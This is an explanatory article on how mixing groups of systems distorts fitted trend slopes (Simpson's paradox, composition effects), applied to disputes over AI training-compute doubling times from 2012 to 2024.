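# Composition effects in technology trend lines: what happens when different kinds of systems are fitted together

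## How mixing groups changes a fitted slope

A composition effect is the part of a fitted trend that comes from changes in which kinds of systems are in the data. It can arise whenever an analyst fits one line to a dataset that contains several kinds of systems, as most technology datasets do. A list of AI models may include both small research models and very large commercial ones, and a list of electric vehicles may include both city cars and pickup trucks. Each kind, or group, starts from its own level and improves at its own rate. The mix, or each group's share of the data, also changes over time. The slope of a single line fitted to all the data therefore combines progress within the groups with changes in the mix.

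People use the pooled slope, which comes from fitting one line to all groups together, to make forecasts. If it doesn't match the slope of any one group, a forecast for any group will be off by a little more each year. For this reason, analysts of training compute (the number of arithmetic operations in the final training run of an AI model) have sometimes fitted large-scale and regular-scale models separately. Arithmetic alone can't settle whether to pool or split the groups, but it does determine how far the pooled slope can differ from the slopes of lines fitted to each group separately.

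### Slopes and doubling times on a log plot

On a log plot, equal vertical distances represent equal multiples. The step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100, and each is one order of magnitude (OOM), a factor of ten. A quantity that grows by the same factor every year rises by the same height every year, so its line is straight. A larger yearly factor makes the line steeper.

The yearly growth factor is 10 raised to the slope in orders of magnitude (OOM) a year. The doubling time in years is 0.301 divided by the slope, because a doubling is 0.301 OOM.

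| Slope (OOM a year) | Yearly factor | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.26 | 36 months |
| 0.2 | 1.58 | 18 months |
| 0.3 | 2.0 | 12 months |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 7.2 months |
| 0.6 | 4.0 | 6 months |
| 1.0 | 10 | 3.6 months |

Small differences in the left-hand column compound quickly. Over five years, growth of 0.3 OOM a year multiplies a quantity by 32, while growth of 0.5 OOM a year multiplies it by 316.

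Least squares, the usual way to fit the line, minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances to the points. On a log plot, the vertical positions are logarithms, so the line follows the average logarithm at each date. It describes a typical system rather than the record holder, and its height at any date depends on which systems are in the data then.

### The pooled slope as a weighted sum

Write t for the date of a system and y for the logarithm of whatever the plot measures. Let T and Y be the averages of t and y over the whole dataset. The least-squares slope is

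pooled slope = Σ(t − T)(y − Y) ÷ Σ(t − T)²

where Σ means a sum over all systems. Now split each system's distance from the overall average date into two pieces: its distance from the average date of its own group, and the distance of that group's average from the overall average. Do the same for y, then multiply out. The cross terms cancel, because distances from a group's own average add up to zero within the group. What remains is

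pooled slope = (V₁b₁ + V₂b₂ + … + V₀m) ÷ (V₁ + V₂ + … + V₀)

The group slopes are b₁, b₂ and so on, and V₁, V₂ and so on measure how much dates vary inside each group (the sum of squared distances from the group's average date). The slope m belongs to a line through the group averages, with one point per group. V₀ measures how far apart in time those averages lie, counting each group once for every system in it. The denominator is the total variation in dates. Each group slope is therefore weighted by its group's share of that total, and m gets the remaining weight.

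*DIRECT* (2026), a paper on how audiences respond to visual content, gives a compact version that merges all the group slopes into one "within" slope, and credits the result to Mundlak (1978). The pooled slope minus the within slope equals the between-group weight times the difference between the between-group slope and the within slope. The pooled and within slopes are equal only if the groups have the same average date or if the line through their averages has the same slope as the trend within them. The weights depend on which systems appear in the data and when, so the analyst does not choose them.

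Each group's average must be weighted by the number of systems in the group when the line through the averages is fitted. *Aggregation Distortion in Multilevel Mediation* (2026) proves that the sum generally doesn't balance if the line is unweighted. With only two groups, the weighting makes no difference because only one line passes through two points.

Groups with the same number of systems can have very different weights in the pooled slope. Variation in dates grows with the square of the time span, so thirty models spread evenly over ten years carry 25 times the weight of thirty spread evenly over two. Suppose both sets centre on the same date, and the ten-year set grows at 0.2 OOM a year while the two-year set grows at 0.6. The pooled slope is 0.22, whereas equal weights would give 0.4.

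*Elliptical Insights* (2013), an article that explains regression through the geometry of ellipses, shows that the pooled slope always lies between the common within-group slope and the slope of the line through the group averages. Its simulation has five groups of ten points, and the line through their averages has a slope of about 1. When the slope inside every group is +0.5, the weighted sum gives a pooled slope near 0.8. When the slope inside every group is −0.5, the pooled slope is still positive, at roughly 0.4. The between-group slope gets more weight because the group averages lie far apart on the horizontal axis.

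A line fitted to group averages can differ from the trend within every group. *Elliptical Insights* describes William Robinson's 1950 study of the 1930 US census, in which states with more foreign-born residents had higher literacy (a correlation of 0.526), although foreign-born individuals were less likely to be literate (−0.118). Immigrants had tended to settle in states where literacy was already high. Nor can the slope between countries or groups be inferred from the slopes within them. Working out the overall trend in a technology dataset requires knowing how the mix of groups changed, as well as the slope within each group.

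### A moving mix across a level gap

The weighted sum becomes much easier to read with two groups that grow at the same rate. Let both have slope b, and let the upper group sit d orders of magnitude above the lower one at every date. The distance d is the level gap. At a date when the upper group makes up a share s of the systems, the average logarithm is the lower group's level plus d × s. If the share rises by p a year, the average climbs each year by b, because every system improves, and by a further d × p, because more of the systems come from the upper group:

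pooled slope = b + d × p

The composition effect is d × p, so mixing groups changes the fitted slope only when the groups sit at different levels and the mix shifts over time.

For example, suppose both groups improve at b = 0.3 OOM a year, which is a doubling every 12 months, and values in the upper group are 2 OOM (100 times) higher than in the lower. If the upper group's share rises from zero to 50% over five years, then p = 0.1 a year and the pooled slope is 0.3 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.5 OOM a year. The apparent doubling time falls from 12 months to 7.2, although neither group has sped up.

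The longer formula gives the same answer and shows that the extra 0.2 comes from the difference between the two groups' averages. If the systems arrive evenly over the five years, the lower group accounts for 72% of the variation in dates, the upper group for 17%, and the distance between their average dates for 11%. The upper group's average is 1.1 years later and 2.3 OOM higher than the lower group's, so the line through the two averages has a slope of 2.1. Giving that slope a weight of 11% and the slope of 0.3 within each group a combined weight of 89% produces a fitted slope of 0.5.

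A group's share cannot exceed 100%, which limits how long the effect can last. If the upper group's share kept rising by 0.1 a year, it would reach 100% after another five years, and the overall trend would then fall back to 0.3. Someone who had extrapolated 0.5 would see growth slow sharply, again with no change in growth within either group. Over any period, a changing mix can add no more than the full level gap, which here is 2 OOM, or a factor of 100.

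If the lower group instead gains share at 0.2 a year while both groups still grow at 0.3, the upper group's share changes by −0.2 a year and the pooled slope is 0.3 − 2 × 0.2 = −0.1. If the data begin with only upper-group systems and end five years later with only lower-group systems, each group has improved 32-fold while the average logarithm has dropped by half an order of magnitude. A reader who didn't know about the two groups would conclude that the technology was getting worse. Cheap, small versions of a product can have this effect on a trend when many of them enter a market that used to consist of large ones.

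### Three strengths and two sources

In the mildest case, the pooled slope falls between the group slopes and matches none of them. If half the systems grow at 0.2 OOM a year and half at 0.6, with the same spread of dates and a constant mix, the pooled slope is 0.4. That is a doubling every nine months, but one group doubles every eighteen months and the other every six. Over five years the slow group grows 10-fold and the fast group 1,000-fold, while a forecast from the pooled slope gives 100-fold, which is wrong by a factor of ten for each group. *Elliptical Insights* calls mistaking a pooled slope for the slope within groups the "marginal fallacy", and stresses that the error matters whenever the two slopes differ materially, even if they have the same sign.

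In a stronger form of the effect, the pooled slope falls outside the range of the group slopes, as when two groups growing at 0.3 produced a pooled slope of 0.5. A weighted average of the group slopes always lies within that range, so an out-of-range result must come from the between-group term. The cause is a mix of groups that changes with the variable on the horizontal axis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) describes the equivalent for measures of association, the "amalgamation paradox", which Good and Mittal identified in 1987.

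The strongest effect is a reversal of sign, in which the slope is positive within every group but negative in the pooled data, or vice versa. This is Simpson's paradox in the strict sense. Reversals are a minority of the cases in which the pooled slope falls outside the range of the group slopes. In the iris measurements often used in statistics courses, for example, sepal length and sepal width are positively correlated within each species but slightly negatively correlated across the whole sample.

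Writers do not always hold to the strict definition of Simpson's paradox, which requires a reversal in every category. *Reversals of Least-Squares Estimates and Model-Independent Estimation for Directions of Unique Effects* (2015) describes the paradox in terms of the least-squares slope within each category, and notes that the most famous example does not meet the definition. The University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of men and 35% of women to its graduate programmes in the 1970s, according to Scientific American's *How a statistical paradox can make research findings fall apart*. Women did better than men in four of the six largest departments, and the bias vanished or changed direction in many departments but did not reverse in all of them. The overall gap still came from the mix of applications, because women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants.

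Strength is one way to sort these effects. The other is by source, and there are two: a mix that moves across a level gap, and group slopes that differ. They can occur separately or together, and the growth of the average logarithm at any one date shows both. If the upper group has slope b₁ and share s, and the lower group has slope b₂, then

growth of the average = s × b₁ + (1 − s) × b₂ + d × p

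where d is the level gap at that date and p the yearly change in the upper group's share. The opening terms average the group slopes by their current shares. The last term is the moving mix. With equal shares, slopes of 0.4 and 0.2, a gap of 2 OOM and a share rising at 0.1 a year, the group slopes contribute 0.3 and the mix contributes 0.2. Growth is then 0.5, faster than either group.

When groups grow at different rates and their shares change, the overall trend can bend even though each group follows a straight line. Suppose two groups start at the same level, one growing at 0.2 OOM a year and the other at 0.4, and the faster group's share rises steadily from 0% to 100% over ten years. At the start, the average grows at 0.2 OOM a year. By the tenth year it grows at 0.6, because the faster group is 2 OOM ahead and still gaining share. Once the slower group has gone, growth drops to 0.4.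 An analyst who looked only at the combined points would report that the doubling time had shortened from eighteen months to six and then lengthened to nine, and might look for a breakthrough and a slowdown that never happened.

### From Pearson to Blyth

Statisticians worked out most of this long before anyone plotted the progress of computers. Karl Pearson worked out the case for continuous variables in an 1899 memoir with Lee and Bramley-Moore. Royal Holloway's bibliography of his work, *Karl Pearson*, lists the memoir under the inheritance of fertility in people and racehorses. Four years later, George Udny Yule restated the result in *Notes on the Theory of Association of Attributes in Statistics*. He wrote that if two records each show no correlation, pooling them must create a spurious one unless at least one of the variables has the same mean in both.

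This is the weighted sum with every group slope equal to zero, so only the between-group term remains. That term is zero if the groups have the same average date, because its weight is then zero, or the same average level, because its slope is then zero.

Yule's own contribution concerned attributes that a person either has or lacks, and he put it in a section on fallacies from "the mixing of distinct records". Suppose half of all fathers and sons have some trait, only a tenth of mothers and daughters have it, and nobody inherits it. If equal numbers of father–son and mother–daughter records are combined, 30% of all offspring have the trait, but about 43% (13 in 30) of those whose parent has it do. The trait looks heritable because the parents who have it are mostly fathers, whose records are paired with sons, and sons have the trait more often than daughters.

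Yule also showed that the size of the spurious association is proportional to the association of sex with the trait in the parents multiplied by the association of sex with the trait in the offspring. This has the same form as d × p, so the spurious association disappears when either factor is zero. Yule concluded that a doctor testing an antitoxin on both sexes should give it to the same proportion of each, which sets p to zero by design. Analysts cannot do this with a record of product launches, because the mix depends on which kinds of system companies choose to release and when.

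In *The Interpretation of Interaction in Contingency Tables*, Edward Simpson (1951) wrote that the dangers of amalgamating tables "are well known" and referred readers to a standard textbook for an example. This suggests that the earlier papers had not been as forgotten before 1951 as popular histories, including the one in Scientific American, say. Simpson's contribution was a pair of cases that use identical numbers but call for opposite conclusions.

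In one example, a baby playing with a pack of cards has dirtied some of them, with a preference for red cards and court cards (kings, queens and knaves). Among the dirty cards, 8 of 12 red cards are plain, compared with 5 of 8 black cards. Among the clean cards, 12 of 14 red cards are plain, compared with 15 of 18 black cards. Red cards are therefore more often plain in both groups, but in the full pack 20 of 26 cards of each colour are plain. The combined figure is the sensible one here, because colour and rank are unrelated in a pack of cards and the dirt is an accident.

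Simpson then relabelled the same table as a medical trial. Among men, 8 of 13 treated patients survived and 4 of 7 untreated ones. Among women, 12 of 27 treated patients survived and 2 of 5 untreated ones. In the combined figures, exactly half survived with or without treatment. Simpson argued that the separate figures are the ones to trust here, because nobody could call a treatment worthless when it helps both men and women. The pack of cards and the trial have the same numbers, so deciding which figures to trust requires knowing how the groups came about.

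In comparisons over time, either the pooled figure or the group figures can be the right ones to use, depending on the question. Overall US unemployment was lower in January 2009 than in March 1982, even though it was higher at every level of education, because the workforce had become much better educated in between. The Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *Simpson's Paradox* recommends the pooled figure for judging the economy as a whole. Judging how graduates had fared would require the figure for graduates.

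School results show more clearly the risk of splitting data into groups automatically. From 1992 to 2002, the average verbal score of American students on the SAT, a college admission test, rose, but within each band of school grades it fell by between 7 and 12 points. Schools had begun to grade more generously, and the share of students with grades in the A range had grown from 31% to 41%. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, each band lost its best students to the band above, which lowered its average although no student had become any worse. The declines within the bands were therefore an artefact of the change in grading. When systems can move from one group to another over time, or when the boundary itself moves, a group slope can be as misleading as a pooled one.

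In Simpson's tables, the association inside the groups disappears when he combines them. In the examples by Pearson and Yule, combining groups that have no association creates one. None of these examples contains a reversal. A 1934 textbook by Cohen and Nagel had already included a full reversal as an exercise for logic students. In 1972 Colin Blyth coined the name "Simpson's paradox" and stated the reversal formally: an event can be at least as likely with some condition as without it, both when a third factor is present and when that factor is absent, yet be less likely with the condition overall.

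Blyth also used this reversal to challenge a principle of decision theory due to Leonard Savage. Savage held that someone who would prefer an option if they knew an event had happened, and also if they knew it had not, should prefer that option without knowing. Blyth's counterexample was a treatment that does better in each of two groups of patients but worse overall. Someone betting on which patient will do better would choose a treated patient if they knew the group, whichever it was, but an untreated patient if they did not. This happens because the groups differ in how often patients receive the treatment, so learning that a patient was treated also gives evidence about the patient's group. Dates on a technology plot give the same kind of evidence, since knowing that a system appeared in 2025 rather than 2015 helps predict which group it belongs to.

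### How often trends reverse

A reversal needs several conditions to hold at once, but reversals do occur in real data. Allen Downey, who had for years been undecided about whether they matter in practice, went looking for them after he came across an example in US wages. Between 2000 and 2018, real wages rose for full-time employees overall but fell at every level of education. Downey explained that this happened because the share of workers at each level changed. His search also followed *Can you Trust the Trend* (Alipourfard, Fennell and Lerman, 2018), which found several reversals in data from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange.

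In *Old optimists and young pessimists*, Downey used the General Social Survey, which has asked Americans the same questions for decades. He plotted the answers to about 120 questions against time and grouped respondents in nine ways, including by sex, religion, party, education and decade of birth. About 10 of the roughly 1,000 combinations met the strict definition, in which every group moves one way and the total moves the other. He found most of those uninteresting, usually because the true trend was curved and a straight line described it badly.

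One example that survived his scrutiny shows how a changing mix of groups can reverse a trend. The share of people who think that others mostly try to be helpful has risen over time within each generation, but fallen in the population as a whole. Americans born before 1940 are much more trusting than those born later, so the overall share falls as they die.

In a broader search, Downey (*In Search Of*, 2021) replaced time on the horizontal axis with other survey questions and tried 84,118 combinations. He found 19 reversals, many of them noise. Across all his searches, he found about 100 reversals in nearly 100,000 attempts. Noise can easily produce reversals. Downey estimated that with three groups and no real trend anywhere, the chance that all three slope against the total is one in eight. The true chance should be lower, because his estimate treats the total as independent of the groups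 that make it up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites simulations by Pavlides and Perlman (2009) that put the probability of a reversal in randomly generated tables between 0 and 3%, though according to the encyclopedia it is doubtful how far the sampling assumptions apply to real datasets.

Reversals were more common in the search with time on the horizontal axis (about 1 combination in 100) than in the broader search (about 1 in 4,400). The comparison is loose because the groupings and questions differed. Still, we would expect a difference in this direction from the formula, because a population's mix of birth decades or education levels changes steadily over time, and there is much less reason for it to vary with people's confidence in the press.

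Full reversals are probably rare in technology data too, for a different reason. Most groups of systems improve fast, and the pooled slope changes sign only if the shift in mix outweighs that improvement. If two groups each double every year and sit 2 OOM apart, the lower group would have to gain more than 15 percentage points of share a year, which it could do for less than seven years. But Downey counted only reversals, and a trend line can mislead badly without one. In the same example, a shift of 5 points a year towards the upper group raises the pooled slope from 0.3 to 0.4 OOM a year and cuts the apparent doubling time from twelve months to nine, and a search for reversals would miss it.

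## Training compute from 2012 to 2022: one trend or two

Between 2018 and 2022, three analyses of the training compute of notable AI models found very different growth rates. The first found a doubling every 3.4 months. The second found that growth had slowed to a doubling time of more than two years. The third, *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022), put the doubling time at about six months and argued that the earlier analysts had each fitted one line to two kinds of model.

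### A doubling every 3.4 months

Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez published the first estimate of growth in training compute in OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018). They plotted 15 systems, from AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that popularized deep learning, to AlphaZero, a board-game program that DeepMind announced in December 2017. On their best-fitting line, compute doubled every 3.4 months, or grew roughly tenfold a year. It had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, whereas the two-year doubling of Moore's law would have produced only sevenfold growth. The post first gave the doubling time as 3.5 months, the figure that AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* records.

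Few developers stated how much compute they had used, so Amodei and Hernandez estimated it. Where a paper described the network in enough detail, they counted the operations for one training example and multiplied by the number of examples and passes. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and an assumed utilization, usually 33%. For AlexNet the two methods gave 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is about 10²⁰ operations). They aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, which is good enough on a plot that spans more than five orders of magnitude.

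Amodei and Hernandez's choice of systems had more influence on the result. They chose results that were well known, came with enough information to estimate compute, and "used a lot of compute for their time". They put recent results that used only modest compute in an appendix and left them out of the fit. This was sensible because they wanted to track the largest training runs, but it means that their 3.4-month doubling time is not an estimate for AI models in general.

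In a 2022 report for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser still extrapolated the 3.4-month doubling and concluded that cost, chip supply and engineering difficulties would soon end it. They thought a slowdown might already have begun.

### Less than one doubling in three years

Lyzhov (2021), in *“AI and Compute” trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, had already reported such a slowdown. He added later models to OpenAI's chart and found that the compute used in the largest training run had less than doubled between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times between 2015 and 2018. Staying on the old trend line would have required a model trained with about 100 times the compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model.

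Sevilla and colleagues summarized his result as a doubling time of more than two years. He compared two record holders, GPT-3 and AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind had published two and a half years earlier. GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute. Taken literally, that pace means compute would take more than four years to double.

A comparison of records can depend on the estimate for a single system. Lyzhov put AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, at 2 × 10²³ FLOP, about level with AlphaGo Zero. A reader pointed to an older calculation of 2.4 × 10²⁴, which would have left the trend roughly intact. Lyzhov replied that the older figure was based on a misreading of how DeepMind had trained the program's many agents. Another comment then corrected Lyzhov's figure to 6 × 10²², on the grounds that he had confused chips with the boards that carry them. The highest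 and lowest of these estimates differ by a factor of 40.

### A larger dataset and a rule for splitting it

Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 "milestone" models from 1952 to 2022. Each had to involve learning, have experimental results and advance the state of the art. It also had to meet at least one criterion for notability, such as more than 1,000 citations, historical importance or use in an important product. Models from 2020 onwards had had little time to gather citations, so for these they relied on their own judgement.

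The researchers knew that these choices could affect the slope. Little-cited papers tend to report experiments that use little compute, so adding them evenly across the years would have lowered the line without changing its slope. But recent obscure papers are easier to find than old ones, so a wider search would probably have added more small models to the later years. The search itself would then have caused the moving mix described in the previous section.

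To estimate the uncertainty of each slope, they drew 1,000 bootstrap samples from the data, fitted a line to each, and reported the range that held the middle 95% of the slopes. They also multiplied every compute estimate in each sample by a random number between ½ and 2, because they expected most of their estimates to be right within a factor of two.

To separate large-scale from regular-scale models, they compared each model with others published at about the same time (within two years in one description of the method, 1.5 in another). With y as the logarithm of training compute, a model's Z-score is

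Z = (y − average y of nearby models) ÷ standard deviation of y among nearby models

A model from about 2016 or later counts as large-scale if its Z-score is at least 0.76. The standard deviation among models of similar date is about 1.3 OOM, so the threshold is about ten times the compute of a typical model from that time. The authors also dropped five models with a Z-score below −2, mostly from unusual domains such as poker. In both cases they first picked the models by eye, then looked for a threshold that would reproduce their choice.

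### What the split does to the doubling times

The table gives the doubling times in months that Sevilla and colleagues found, with the 95% range and the number of models.

| Period | All models | Regular-scale | Large-scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2012 to Dec 2017 | 3.7 (2.8–6.2), 31 models | 4.5 (3.2–7.8), 24 models | 3.0 (2.1–3.5), 7 models, from Sept 2015 |
| Dec 2017 to Feb 2022 | 4.5 (3.3–7.1), 62 models | 4.2 (3.1–6.0), 47 models | 8.7 (5.4–14.6), 15 models |
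| 2016 to 2022 | 6.7 (4.9–10.0), 79 models | 5.9 (4.4–7.9), 60 models | 10.7 (7.9–25.6), 19 models |
| Sept 2012 to Feb 2022 | 5.7 (4.9–6.8), 93 models | 5.7 (5.0–6.8), 72 models | 10.7 (7.8–27.2), 19 models, from Sept 2015 |

In each of the first three rows, the pooled value lies between the values for the two groups. This is the mildest form of composition effect. Compute rises in every group and in the total, so the trend does not reverse.

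Up to 2017, fitting regular-scale and large-scale models together gives a growth rate of 0.98 OOM a year, against 0.80 for regular-scale models alone. The pooled rate is higher because the large-scale models all appeared in the last two and a quarter years of the period and used far more compute than the rest, which raised the late end of the line. After 2017, large-scale models were present from the start and their compute grew more slowly, so the pooled rate is slightly lower than the regular-scale one (0.80 against 0.86). Over the whole decade the two effects cancel, and the doubling time is 5.7 months with or without the large-scale models.

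The effect of mixing groups on OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time depends on the order of the corrections. The larger dataset has twice as many systems for the same period and gives a doubling time of 3.7 months. Removing the large-scale models lengthens this to 4.5 months, and extending the period to 2022 lengthens it to 5.7. In this order, mixing explains about 40% of the difference in slope between 3.4 and 5.7 months. If the period is extended first, the pooled doubling time goes from 3.7 to 5.7 months, and removing the large-scale models afterwards doesn't change it.

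The trends fitted to the shorter periods are also shaky. Moving the start from December 2017 back to 2016 adds only 17 models to the pooled fit but lengthens the doubling time from 4.5 to 6.7 months. Training compute for regular-scale models doubled every 4.5 months in the first period and every 4.2 in the second, but every 5.7 over the two together, because the fitted lines step down where the periods meet. The first regular-scale line ends at about 10²⁰ FLOP in December 2017, and the second begins at 2 × 10¹⁹. For all models, the step is from 10²¹ to 5 × 10¹⁹, a factor of 20. Training compute for typical milestone models is unlikely to have fallen that much overnight. More likely, the kinds of models in the dataset changed around then, or chance made both short lines too steep. Either way, the ten-year figures deserve more trust than those for the shorter periods, which are the subject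 of most of the dispute.

### Two readings of the same data

Sevilla and colleagues saw two ways to interpret these numbers. In the first, a single trend slowed from doubling about every four months before the end of 2017 to doubling every five months afterwards. In the second, a new trend of large-scale models split off in late 2015 with AlphaGo, DeepMind's first Go program, while compute for regular-scale models kept growing at its old pace. Under this second interpretation, OpenAI's figure was too high because Amodei and Hernandez had mixed the two groups just as the new one appeared.

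The authors preferred the second reading for two reasons. They thought it better predicted what happened after 2017, whereas Lyzhov had shown that OpenAI's single trend did not continue past that year. They also thought the large-scale models arose because, from 2016, companies had become willing to spend far more on a few flagship projects than earlier trends suggested.

The first reason is weaker than it sounds because the two groups were defined in 2022, when the models from after 2017 were already known. The two-trend account fits those models but did not predict them. A real forecasting test came later. Lyzhov's slowdown also remains after the data are split. The training compute of large-scale models doubled every 3.0 months before December 2017 and every 8.7 months after it, and the 95% ranges of those two figures do not overlap. The ranges for the pooled values of 3.7 and 4.5 months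 overlap almost completely. Lyzhov was looking at the largest runs, and growth in their compute did slow, whether or not they form a separate group.

That finding has its own weakness, because the earlier figure rests on seven models. A few programs also change the trend in a separate analysis by the same researchers, which covers record-setting models, each of which used more compute than any before it. Record compute doubled about once a year from 2015 to 2022 if AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero are included, but about as fast as it had between 2010 and 2015 if they are left out. Both programs date from 2017, so including them makes growth look faster before that year and slower after it.

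Sevilla and colleagues suggested four explanations for the slower growth of large-scale models: the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, the difficulty of building very large computing clusters, limited budgets, and large models that companies did not publish. The last would be another composition effect. If companies stop publishing their biggest models, the later data lack those models and the upper line flattens, even if compute keeps growing as before.

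OpenAI's original post offers an alternative to the second reason, funding. Amodei and Hernandez attributed much of the growth in 2016 and 2017 to researchers finding ways to train on many more chips in parallel, helped by faster connections and specialized chips. They also mentioned researchers' willingness to pay, so the two explanations are compatible. But removing a technical limit for everyone doesn't by itself create two groups; some developers must also have taken advantage of the change while others did not.

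### A label for the most expensive models

The sharpest criticism came from StellaAthena, a commenter on the LessWrong forum, where Jsevillamol, Villalobos and colleagues (2022) had posted a summary of the paper (Jsevillamol is Sevilla's user name). To her, the large-scale models seemed to be just a handful of each year's most expensive models under a different label. She asked on what basis Turing NLG, GPT-J, GShard and Switch, all language models with large training runs, did not belong to the large-scale era. She also suspected that a slightly different sample of papers could lead to wildly different conclusions.

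Sevilla agreed that suspicion was reasonable and described the selection as "half intuition and half convenience". He named 13 models that could be classed either way, including three of StellaAthena's four. But he defended the distinction because he believed that companies had abruptly raised their budgets for some flagship models around 2016. He wrote that a single trend that sped up and then slowed was "not an entirely unreasonable interpretation" but explained the jumps of that time less well. He also said that trying other samples had not changed the conclusions much. Another commenter, A Ray, acknowledged that the authors had done some work to separate the eras, but agreed with StellaAthena about the four models.

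Sevilla and colleagues then added a test to the paper. They lowered the threshold twice, which moved more models into the large-scale group, and refitted both lines for 2016 to 2022. For comparison, the middle column below adds how many models would exceed each threshold if all 83 came from a single bell curve.

| Threshold | Large-scale models | Expected from one bell curve | Doubling time, large-scale | Doubling time, regular-scale |
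|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 20 | 19 | 10.3 months | 6.0 months |
| 0.60 | 26 | 23 | 10.7 months | 6.0 months |
| 0.54 | 32 | 24 | 11.6 months | 6.7 months |

The doubling times barely change, although the large-scale group grows by more than half. This answers part of the objection, since it shows that the result does not depend on exactly how borderline models such as Turing NLG are classified.

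The test does not show whether there are two groups at all. Suppose the data were a single trend with random scatter, and we fitted one line to the highest fifth of the points near each date and another to the rest. The first line would run above the second wherever we put the cut, because we chose its points for being high. If the scatter stayed the same over time, each line would also have about the same slope as the original trend, and moving the cut would hardly change it. We would therefore expect a stable result at three thresholds whether there was one trend or two.

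Simply picking out the highest points could produce a gap of about the size observed. If a bell curve is cut at 0.76 standard deviations above its mean, the average of the upper part is about 1.7 standard deviations above the average of the lower part. The pooled line for 2016 to 2022 explains a third of the variation in compute. If the models were spread evenly over those years, the scatter around the line would be about 1.3 orders of magnitude (OOM), and the gap between the groups would be about 2.3 OOM. The two lines that Sevilla and colleagues fitted are 3.1 OOM apart at the start of the period and 1.5 OOM apart at the end, an average of 2.3. The calculation is rough, so the close match is partly luck. But when the highest points have been picked out first, a gap of two orders of magnitude is no evidence for two populations.

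The paper also treats continuity as a further sign that the large-scale trend was separate. With the large-scale models removed, training compute for the remaining models doubled every 5.9 months after 2016, close to the 5.3 months for all models between 2010 and 2016. But removing the top of a single trend would also leave its slope unchanged, so this similarity also fails to show whether there was one trend or two.

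The difference in slope is harder to attribute to the way the models were divided. Dividing one trend with steady scatter should give roughly parallel lines, but the fitted lines converge. Compute doubled every 5.9 months for regular-scale models and every 10.7 months for large-scale ones. The authors acknowledged that this difference could be due to chance, and the two 95% ranges just touch at 7.9 months. The rule for classifying models as large-scale may also contribute. A model from early 2022 can be compared only with older models, whose average compute is lower. The threshold is therefore lower towards the end of the period than it would otherwise be, so smaller models count as large-scale and the upper line flattens somewhat. At the fitted rates the two lines would meet around 2027, which the definition of large-scale rules out, so they can't both describe lasting trends.

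### Evidence that could separate the groups

All of these difficulties arise because the models were sorted into size classes by compute, the variable on the vertical axis, and those classes were supposed to explain differences in compute. Better evidence would have to come from the shape of the distribution or from some fact about the models other than their compute.

If the models formed two distinct groups, we would expect few of them to fall between the two trend lines at any date. The threshold test allows a rough check. Twelve of the 83 models have Z-scores between 0.54 and 0.76, just below the cut, where a single bell curve would put about six. That region is crowded rather than sparse. This doesn't refute the two-trend account, because there are so few models and because two groups with wide scatter can overlap and fill the gap. But it doesn't support a division at that point.

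Applying the rule to earlier years would provide another check. The paper uses it only from about 2016, although some models must always have used far more compute than the average for their date. If the gap between the highest-compute models and their neighbours was much larger in 2016 to 2021 than in 2010 to 2015, the case for a split around 2016 would be stronger, whereas a similar gap would mean that nothing new had appeared. But the dataset has only 20 models from 2010 to 2016, of which perhaps four or five would pass the threshold.

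A marker that does not depend on compute would be more convincing than either. Budget is the obvious candidate, since the paper's explanation for the split is about money. The paper cites outside cost estimates for three of the flagship models but describes them as rough, and a cost estimate calculated from a model's compute is only the same variable in another unit. The budget a company approved before training would help, as would the model's stated purpose, such as a public match or a product. An analyst could then sort the models without looking at the chart and see whether the groups differ in level and slope.

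Sorting models by project would also produce different groups than sorting them by compute. One of Sevilla's 13 borderline models is T5-3B, the smaller of two versions of Google's language model T5 in the dataset. A compute threshold can separate the two versions, but if the real division is between flagship projects and ordinary research, they belong together because they came from the same project.

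Sevilla and colleagues acknowledged these doubts, writing that they were "not confident in the distinction between large-scale and regular-scale models" and that without inside knowledge they could not tell whether the flagship models were a different category or the continuation of a trend. Epoch AI, the research organization that maintains the database, published a summary of the paper, *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022). The summary describes the three eras as one of the paper's more speculative contributions and raises the possibility that the large-scale trend is noise.

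On this evidence, the firmest result is that training compute doubled about every six months over the decade, because the estimate is the same whether or not the models are split into two groups. The slowdown among the largest runs is fairly well supported but depends on a handful of models, and it remains unproven that large-scale models form a separate population. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models grows by 4-5x per year* (2024) replaced the Z-score with a simpler definition, the ten largest models at any time, which still sorts models by their compute.

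## Redrawing the groups: frontier models and language models since 2022

When Epoch AI updated the training-compute trend in May 2024, it had 333 estimates for notable models since 2010, up from 98 two years earlier. Compute for notable models had grown 4.1x a year (0.61 OOM), close to the 4.4x in the 2022 paper. Compute for the largest ones, which Epoch AI now called frontier models, had grown faster, at 5.3x a year (0.72 OOM). In the 2022 paper, compute for the large-scale group had grown only 2.3x a year from 2016 to 2022, much more slowly than for the other models. Most of this reversal comes from a new definition of the group and a longer period, so it is weak evidence that compute growth for large models sped up after 2022.

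### Ten places instead of a threshold

A frontier model is one that, when it came out, was among the ten largest by training compute of all models released so far. The threshold rises whenever a new model enters the top ten. Epoch AI preferred this ranking to the Z-score because it is simpler, less sensitive to outliers and to models with little compute, and closer to the researchers' intuitive idea of a frontier model.

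A top-ten ranking is less sensitive to added models than the Z-score rule is. Under the Z-score rule, a batch of small models or one enormous model moves the threshold for every model published around the same time. In the ranking, a small model outside the top ten has no effect, and an enormous one takes only one of the ten places.

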